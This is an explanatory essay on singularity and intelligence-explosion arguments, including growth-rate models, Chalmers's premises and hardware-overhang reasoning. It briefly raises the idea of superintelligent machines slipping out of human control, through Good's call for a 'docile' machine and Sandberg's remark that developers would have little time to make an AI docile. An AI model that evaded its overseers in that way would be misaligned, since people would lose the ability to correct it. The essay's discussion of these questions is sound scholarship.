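# Whether a technological singularity requires endlessly improving hardware, and how the case for it differs from the case for superintelligence

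## What human-level AI, superintelligence and singularity mean

The technological singularity is, roughly, a hypothetical future event in which machines take over the work of improving machines, and progress becomes far faster than anything in human history. Writers use the term for several different claims. Some mean change too rapid to predict, others mean the arrival of machines smarter than people, and a few passages in the literature describe intelligence rising to infinity by a definite date. Superintelligence is a simpler idea. It means an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, no matter how quickly AI reaches that level.

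People often discuss the singularity and superintelligence together, so an objection to the first can seem to apply to both. Computers cannot improve forever, because any computer has only limited matter and energy to work with. If the singularity requires endless improvement, it will not happen, and superhuman AI can then seem unlikely too. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, thought the word "singularity" had misled people into assuming that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so into dismissing the whole subject as unphysical. Whether they were right to dismiss it depends on what "singularity" and "superintelligence" mean.

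### Levels of ability

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines three levels of artificial intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

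*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is what "human-level AI" ordinarily means. The researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already. Frontier models have constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but the researchers still consider today's models not general enough to count as AGI.

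Under this definition, an ASI (artificial superintelligence) must outperform organisations, not just individuals. It reliably does better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and let it solve the problem. AlphaGo and AlphaFold do not qualify, because each outperforms every human at only one task (playing the board game Go and predicting protein structures, respectively).

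Genewein and colleagues place a theoretical limit, Universal AI, above superintelligence. Universal AI is the agent with the best possible average score across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, and no computer can run it exactly. Superintelligence therefore falls below a known limit on their account, as it does on Chalmers's. Because both accounts put superintelligence at a finite level of ability, a limit on computing would rule it out only if it kept machines below that level.

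Chalmers stipulates that a machine does not become more intelligent just by running faster. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed "weak superhumanity", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something beyond greater speed. He illustrated the difference by asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give a dog's mind, run very fast, any human insight.

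### The two meanings of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" is confusing because it has two unrelated meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 as a name for the thesis, which he rejected, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things (quoted in Lee 2002, *Strong AI*). The contrasting position, weak AI, holds only that machines can act intelligently (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Artificial Intelligence*). But futurists often use "strong AI" to mean a machine with human-level ability, whether or not it has a mind.

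The argument about superintelligence depends only on what machines can do. Searle doubted that the right behaviour guarantees understanding, but someone can share that doubt and still expect a machine to design things better than any living engineer. Vinge therefore seems to have been mistaken in listing Searle's critique among the reasons a singularity might never come. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The computer scientist Ed Felten, who is sceptical of the singularity, also judged intelligence by behaviour when a reader raised the issue under *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

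### How the word "singularity" entered the subject

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technological progress. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers usually credit the phrase to von Neumann, but the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

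The ideas of an ultraintelligent machine and an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who never used the word "singularity" for them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

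Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, because making human brains by the usual method is easier. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Good gives no growth rate in the passage and doesn't describe any quantity going to infinity.

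Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the idea in a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the main passage, in which Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. In the 1993 essay, Vinge called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and said that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches. The essay allows for several routes to such minds, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improved human biology.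 Vinge expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030 and described what would follow as an "exponential runaway", although exponential growth never reaches infinity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the term famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected growth to look "essentially vertical" to people without enhanced brains, but to remain finite. In the last chapter, *Epilogue* (2005), he wrote that the Singularity does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory or anything else measurable. He did speculate that a future civilisation might pass any limit by colonising other universes. When the author Kevin Kelly called a mathematical singularity an illusion, Kurzweil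 (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that his metaphor had always referred to the event horizon of a black hole, never to a point of infinity. The event horizon is a boundary that outsiders can hardly see past, where densities are large but finite.

### Three senses and three schools

By 2010 "singularity" had so many meanings that Chalmers sorted them into a loose, a core and a strict sense. In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement (AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better). This doesn't require anything to become infinite. The strict sense is a literal singularity, in which speed and intelligence exceed every finite level within a finite time.

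Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and an advocate of the intelligence explosion, had earlier grouped the field's arguments into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one. Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough for people to date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make the future far weirder than gadgets could. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future without being as clever as the minds in it. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that improved intelligence is used to improve intelligence further. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, as in a nuclear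 chain reaction, and that the process creates superintelligence "before it hits physical limits".

| Chalmers's sense | Nearest of Yudkowsky's schools | Does anything become infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: rapid, unpredictable change | Accelerating Change; Event Horizon | No |
| Core: intelligence explosion | Intelligence Explosion | No |
| Strict: literal singularity | None | Yes |

Vinge's 1993 essay belongs partly in the core row. He thought the future would be unpredictable because superhuman minds would be making it, but he also expected those minds to create still better ones at a quickening pace. The empty cell is more significant than this overlap, because Yudkowsky found no school that fits the strict sense and included physical limits in the explosion school's boldest claim.

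Yudkowsky complained that people lump the schools together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. If someone extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing capacity, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099, the Event Horizon school will object that no human can predict what such minds will do. The Intelligence Explosion school will object that the trend reflects the work of human researchers, and that progress will outrun it once machines do the research.

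Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found that few if any people thought infinite progress plausible. The possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory predicts an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Another of the nine meanings is the emergence of superintelligence, which was how the Singularity Institute, a research organisation, defined the word. Under that definition, superintelligence and the singularity are the same thing, so the opening question does not arise. Perhaps because of this confusion, AI alignment researchers have largely stopped using the word, according to the introductory site AISafety.info.

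### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The strict sense differs from the others by a piece of mathematics, and small numbers are enough to see it. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so it has a constant doubling time. Let both start at 1, with t as the number of years:

| t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2 to the power t |
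|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

The numbers in the right-hand column soon become enormous, but they are finite at every date. They eventually pass any given level, but always take longer to reach a higher one. Moore's law is growth of this kind. Felten estimates that it means a doubling every 18 months, or about a ten-billion-fold increase in fifty years.

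An exponential curve also has no special point where growth takes off. The "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's term for where growth becomes noticeable, depends on how the chart is drawn, as Kelly objected, and it moves if the vertical axis is stretched.

Hyperbolic growth is different, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. The standard example is 1/(1−t):

| t | Hyperbolic: 1/(1−t) | Time until it next doubles | Exponential at the same moment |
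|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1.41 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 1/8 | 1.68 |
| 7/8 | 8 | 1/16 | 1.83 |
| 15/16 | 16 | 1/32 | 1.92 |
| 1023/1024 | 1,024 | 1/2048 | 2.00 |
| 1 | no value | none | 2.00 |

The doubling times are half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Their sum never exceeds one year, so infinitely many doublings fit inside the year. The quantity passes any level N at t = 1 − 1/N, so it reaches a million at t = 0.999999 and passes every finite level before t = 1. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero, and at t = 2 it gives minus one, which is a good reason not to read it as a description of any real machine beyond t = 1. Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of growth to the discussion of AI in 1985, with an argument about computers that design faster computers.

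Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how their speed depends on the size already reached. A linear quantity grows at a constant speed. An exponential quantity grows at a speed proportional to its size, so it grows twice as fast once it has doubled. In the hyperbolic example, the speed is proportional to the square of the size, so the quantity grows four times as fast once it has doubled.

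Growing faster than an exponential is not enough for a literal singularity. Kurzweil claims "double" exponential growth for some technologies, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The function 2^(2^t), for example, passes four billion at t = 5 but is finite at every date. A literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

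Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and added that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second point in a comment below the post. Human population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano seems to be right about the history, but he agreed with Felten that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely. Sandberg sensibly concluded that a hyperbolic curve can fit a stretch of real growth well and then fail near its singularity, when forces outside the model take over. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of AI, with friction slowing growth into an S-curve long before it becomes vertical. They do not know at what point growth will slow, because the automation of AI research has only just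 begun.

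## The view that faster hardware drives the singularity

Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines becoming better designers. In a simpler version, the designers' intelligence stays the same and only their computers improve. Suppose engineers have built a human-level AI. Because it is a program, a computer that is twice as fast will run it twice as fast. If such AIs design the computers they run on, each generation of hardware should arrive sooner than the one before. This is a speed explosion, and its defenders don't have to explain how a mind could make itself more intelligent.

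### Two years, one year, six months

The best-known statement of the idea is a few lines that Yudkowsky (1996) posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. Human researchers were doubling computing power every two years. Yudkowsky inferred that a doubling takes two years of the researchers' own time, or two "subjective" years. Once AIs do the research, each doubling also makes them think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take half as much calendar time. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months.

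| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling | Time since the start | Speed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 5 | 6.5 weeks | 3.875 years | 32 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 3.996 years | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 3.999996 years | 1,048,576 |

After n doublings, the elapsed time is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. The growth is hyperbolic, so Yudkowsky concluded that computing power goes to infinity after four years.

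That conclusion requires doublings that never stop, and physical limits would eventually stop them. But most of the practical benefit comes early. Ten doublings make the machines 1,024 times faster after 3.996 years. Even if hardware never improved again, they would still do a thousand years of human thinking every year. Showing that infinite speed is impossible therefore doesn't rule out the thousandfold speed-up.

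A bigger problem is that the intervals become too short for manufacturing. The tenth doubling in the series takes 34 hours, in which someone has to design and make the new chips, and faster thinking does not make a factory run faster. Suppose one of the original two years is spent on thinking, which speeds up, and the other on building and testing, which doesn't. The doubling time then falls from two years towards one, but never below it. Growth ends up exponential, so there is no literal singularity. A thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, still happens, but it takes about twelve years, compared with four in Yudkowsky's series and twenty at the ordinary pace.

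The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky the next day, objecting that computing power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky had given no real argument that computing power would double every two subjective years. Another member of the list answered the first objection by saying that the computers are already about as intelligent as people when the series begins, and from then on speed alone is enough. That seems right for a speed explosion. Relying on speed alone also appealed to Yudkowsky because Hanson had earlier pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step.

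Hanson's second objection is harder to answer, because the same problem can arise with hardware. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, researchers who think twice as fast only keep pace, and every doubling takes two years. If each takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the doublings still speed up, but the whole series takes eight years. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that past improvements in hardware took a growing research effort, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. This undermines Yudkowsky's assumption that each doubling takes two subjective years, but it would rule out a speed explosion only if the effort at least doubled with each doubling of speed.

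Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument. An essay version of it, which the blogger Laurel Papworth quotes in *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, put the singularity in 2021, but that year passed without human-level AI. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, Yudkowsky (1998) was already less committed to infinity, and allowed that self-improvement might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence. His website now describes everything he wrote in or before 2002 as completely obsolete, and adds that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

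### Solomonoff's research community

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, had already published a more careful model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, included the cost of the machines and let people and AIs work side by side. The model begins when AI has roughly the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists, and it has two equations:

- dc/dt = R × x
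- d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting both people and AIs, and x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI. The first equation makes the community grow by however much computing the money buys. The second makes computing get cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. If the community stayed at its original size, the cost of computing would halve every four years, as Solomonoff thought it was doing in 1985, and this fixes A at 0.1733. Together the equations give

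dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the community's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size. This is hyperbolic growth, and c goes to infinity at a definite date for any positive level of spending. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the entire human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity in 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1, and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the spending.

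Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then and about 100 million dollars forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point would give R = 0.1 and a wait of about eleven years.

He did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the weakest assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling, since its fall had depended on a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. He compared the effect to a century of inventions, including aeroplanes, nuclear power and computers, reaching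 the public in a single year.

Solomonoff's figure of hundredfold growth relies on the part of the curve he had most reason to distrust, the part near the infinity point. When R is 0.1, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before that point, and by then the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks. A year before the point, the research community is only about 11.5 times its original size. If the equations failed then, that would still be an extraordinary change, and the community could go on growing more slowly afterwards.

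### How strong the feedback has to be

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) how far one could weaken assumptions like these before the singularity disappeared. He used W for the world's stock of knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and began with V = e^W, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. He reasoned that independent inventions compound. If a better algorithm halves the calculation needed and a better circuit doubles the number of components in a given space, together they give a fourfold gain.

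When a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do all the research and add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, V = −1/t, which rises slowly for a long time and goes to infinity at t = 0. The singularity still occurs if people also contribute. In that case, knowledge grows linearly at first, then looks exponential for a while, and finally shoots up.

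Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it, and searching through a larger stock may itself take more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed:

| Speed of computers (V) for a given stock of knowledge (W) | Result when computers do the research |
|---|---|
| V = e^W | Singularity |
| V = e^√W | Singularity |
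| V = W² | Singularity |
| V = W | Exponential growth |

So the speed-up from knowledge need not be exponential. V = W² could arise from the modest assumption that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) locates the boundary between exponential growth and a singularity more exactly, using a single quantity x that grows at a rate of x to the power p. Growth is exponential when p is 1, but if p is even slightly above 1, there is a singularity at a finite date. Yudkowsky's series and Moravec's V = −1/t both correspond to p = 2, and Solomonoff's equation approaches the same case as c becomes large.

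The date of the singularity depends heavily on p. If x is initially doubling every two years, the singularity comes after 2.9 years for p = 2, 29 years for p = 1.1 and 289 years for p = 1.01. (Yudkowsky's series lasts four years because his researchers get faster computers only at the end of each doubling.) With p = 1.01, growth would be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential for decades. Moravec's result is therefore weaker than it first looks, because although almost any positive feedback beyond the exponential case gives a singularity on paper, a slight excess is little evidence of one this century. He also found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which is only just beyond the exponential case, gives a double exponential and no singularity.

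In a mailing-list discussion of the 1999 equations, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would waste effort. A reply in the same thread described exercises like Moravec's as attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Finney's objection identified a real gap, since Moravec had weakened his assumption about how knowledge increases computing speed but still assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to speed. If knowledge instead grows at a rate proportional to the square root of computing speed, and speed is the square of knowledge (V = W²), the result is ordinary exponential growth. If speed rises exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W), the equations still produce a singularity under the same square-root assumption.

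### What Kurzweil predicts for 2045

Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 based on a forecast of how much computing the world will produce. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. By the 2040s, the computing capacity that people produce each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, which he called a profound and disruptive transformation. His argument depends mainly on reaching that billionfold level, which is a finite amount of computing.

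The same book describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions" through its merger with machines, in a passage Daniel S. Smith quotes on a Times of Israel blog. Smith also quotes the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), in which Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045. He expects people's minds to run partly on a material millions of times faster than biological tissue, and their intelligence to eventually expand "millions-fold". Kurzweil also gives self-improving AI a role in the sequel, writing that taking humans out of the loop of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress", a passage quoted in The New Republic's *THE PROPHET*.

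Kurzweil also had mathematical reasons for rejecting a literal infinity. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil, in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, said a growth exponent above 1 was hard to justify theoretically. He proposed that the value of a network with n users grows as n log n, because each user gains only a little from each new one. That corresponds to double exponential growth, which is just on the finite side of Moravec's boundary. Kurzweil thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster.

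Sandberg points out that in Kurzweil's model, the resources for computing grow at a steady exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. It would be more natural to assume that an economy with better technology invests more in computing. Sandberg found that with any such feedback, the model has a singularity at a finite date. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 doesn't depend on this, since it requires only that the growth continue until then.

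### From cheap computers to human-level AI

The models of Yudkowsky and Solomonoff begin when machines can already do research as well as people can. Improving hardware is also a reason to expect such machines in the first place. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out this reasoning, which they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. On this reasoning, hardware improvements will make it cheap, within a few decades, to buy more processing power than the human brain has. Programmers will then probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a summary of Sandberg's talk with Shulman, gives a longer version of this "hardware argument", in which human-level AI then leads to an intelligence explosion by 2070.

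Critics usually object that faster hardware does not by itself provide the software needed for intelligence. Some people associated with the argument agreed. Solomonoff thought the most critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to fifty years. Kurzweil wrote that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding the software of intelligence is even more critical.

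Shulman and Sandberg noted that faster machines had greatly improved chess, computer vision and text processing, but that better software had often helped more. Computing capacity had risen a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. They suspected that progress had to wait for rare insights and for experiments that had to be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year probably could not match 1,000 working for ten. This evidence is now dated. Since 2010, researchers have repeatedly made neural networks more capable by training them with more computing power, although this also required new algorithms. The argument that better hardware leads to human-level AI therefore looks stronger than it did then.

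Shulman and Sandberg argued that if software is the limiting factor, the singularity would come later and be more sudden.

If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. They will have little capacity left for more copies, so the explosion can at first go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing insight. When they find it, they will have far more computing power than one AI needs, a surplus known as a hardware overhang. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the insight comes twenty years after the hardware was ready. The money that would originally have run one AI could then run 1,024 copies, or perhaps one AI at 1,024 times the speed. That gain is as large as the gain from ten doublings in Yudkowsky's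 series, and no AI has to design a chip to produce it.

Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. He also thought a sudden singularity would be more dangerous, because societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and whoever moved first would gain a large advantage.

The contrast is less sharp for AI as companies build it today. Training a large neural network takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer with barely enough hardware to train a human-level AI would have enough to run a great many copies as soon as the training finished. There could therefore be an overhang even if hardware had been the limit until then.

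### A speed explosion from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, asks what people would notice during a speed explosion. He imagines a society of virtual minds living inside computers that keep getting faster. He calls these minds insiders and the biological humans watching them outsiders.

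If the computers speed up the minds and their virtual world together, the minds notice no change in themselves or their surroundings, and only the world outside seems to slow down. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling takes two years by their own clocks. After ten doublings, they would remember twenty years of ordinary progress and have hardware about a thousand times faster, while just under four years would have passed outside. They would never experience the singularity, because infinitely many doublings take an infinite amount of their own time.

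Outsiders would see the virtual society speed up until they could no longer follow it. Conversation would become impractical, since at 1,024 times human speed an insider whose question was answered a day later in the outside world would have waited nearly three years. Hutter thought outsiders would eventually be unable to make sense of the computers' output, so they would not witness a singularity in any useful sense, even if one were happening.

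This is why Hutter separates speed from intelligence. When a mind and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, the mind takes the same steps, makes the same mistakes and solves the same problems as before, only in less time. Speed does help a mind if its surroundings stay slow, because it can think more before each decision. A chess player given a thousand times as long for every move will usually play better, but may still never find some ideas.

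Whether a speed explosion could produce superintelligence therefore depends on the definition. By Chalmers's definition it could not, because he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by results, and their benchmark is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work in that time. About 200 copies of an expert-level AI, each running 1,024 times faster than a person, could put in as much in one year, provided the problem needed thought more than slow experiments.

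## The view that an intelligence explosion needs no infinity

Good claimed that intelligent machines would design more intelligent ones, which is a more ambitious claim than a speed explosion. Chalmers turned this claim into an argument with numbered premises, whose conclusion is that there will be superintelligence. Superintelligence is a finite level of ability, so a limited number of improvements is enough to reach it.

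1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, then within decades there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Each holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning wars, shortages, bans or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately keeps the time limits loose. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over half, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

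### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its behaviour. The brain appears to be a machine, like every other organ, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate it in enough detail. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose deny that a conventional computer program could match human thought. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build a system that uses them too.

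Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a selection effect that weakens this argument. Intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, by extraordinary luck, but everyone who wonders about it lives on one of them. Human existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. After reading the commentaries, Chalmers reduced the evolutionary argument to a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), though he counted the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses as some evidence against this objection.

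Chalmers defends the extension premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because even a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. If the first human-level AI came from emulation, fast copies of it could help researchers find one of these other methods.

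The equivalence and extension premises both look stronger now than in 2010. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) judged that progress in deep learning had made the equivalence premise more plausible. Deep learning is also a form of machine learning that developers routinely extend to get better systems. But the extension premise requires only a small step above human level, far less than the many steps the amplification premise requires.

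### The proportionality thesis

Good's reasoning does not guarantee that machines will get far above human level. Even if every machine designs a better one, each improvement might be smaller than the last. To rule this out, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

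A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences, at Berkeley, offered a parody that shows why the thesis needs its own support. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that nobody may know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. The brain's capacity might also limit the process. AI may well be different, because engineers can enlarge a computer in a way that teachers cannot enlarge a pupil's brain. But this difference depends on a fact about computers that Good's reasoning alone doesn't establish.

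The thesis need not hold forever. Chalmers allows it to cover a limited class of systems and a limited number of generations, perhaps 100, and suggests treating superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more capable than they are, each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, and the chain stops after 50 generations. The 49th machine is the first to be more than 100 times as capable as the people who built the first one, and the 50th is about 117 times (1.1⁵⁰) as capable as they are.

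The result is very different if the gains shrink:

| Gain in each generation | Capability after 50 generations (human = 1) | Ceiling | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 117 | None | 49 |
| 10%, then 2% smaller each time (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% …) | 21.6 | 132 | 144 |
| 10%, then a tenth smaller each time (10%, 9%, 8.1% …) | 2.6 | 2.7 | Never |
| 10%, then half as big each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never |
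| 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3% …) | 1.56 | None | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each generation's gain is half the previous one. Capability then levels off 21 per cent above human level, with almost all of that gain coming in the first five generations. If the gains shrink by only 2 per cent each time, capability still has a limit, but that limit is more than a hundred times human level. If the gain is instead 10 per cent divided by the generation number, capability grows without limit, but takes 60 billion billion generations to grow a hundredfold. Superintelligence therefore doesn't require unlimited growth, and unlimited growth doesn't guarantee superintelligence on any useful timescale.

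All these figures assume that one level of intelligence can be a multiple of another. Bales and colleagues point out that if people can only rank levels of intelligence, like places in a race, nobody can state the proportionality thesis. Chalmers responds by replacing intelligence with a specific ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Suppose a hundredfold gain in some kind of reasoning requires a thousandfold gain in programming ability. If programming ability grows by 10 per cent per generation, that takes 73 generations. This answer is only partial because programming ability also needs a scale on which one level can be a multiple of another.

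### Where hardware enters

None of the three premises involves hardware. Chalmers brings it in to explain why superintelligence would arrive within decades. He argues that machines above human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each generation will take less time.

Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, but he also combines them. If each doubling of speed in Yudkowsky's series also made the machines 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both could still rise far beyond human level in a relatively short time.

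The 50-generation chain shows how much depends on speed. In every case below, a generation takes two years at human speed and the last machine is 117 times as capable as people.

| What happens to speed | Time for 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Machines never get faster | 100 years |
| Speed doubles each generation, then stops at 1,024 times human speed | 4 years and 1 month |
| The same, but one of the two years is building and testing, which never gets faster | 52 years |

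If all hardware progress stops after ten doublings, the last machine arrives only about four weeks later than it would in a speed explosion that never ends. A slow manufacturing step delays it by 48 years. Chalmers's timetable can therefore hold without endless hardware improvement, but only if machines think much faster than people and the rest of the work keeps up.

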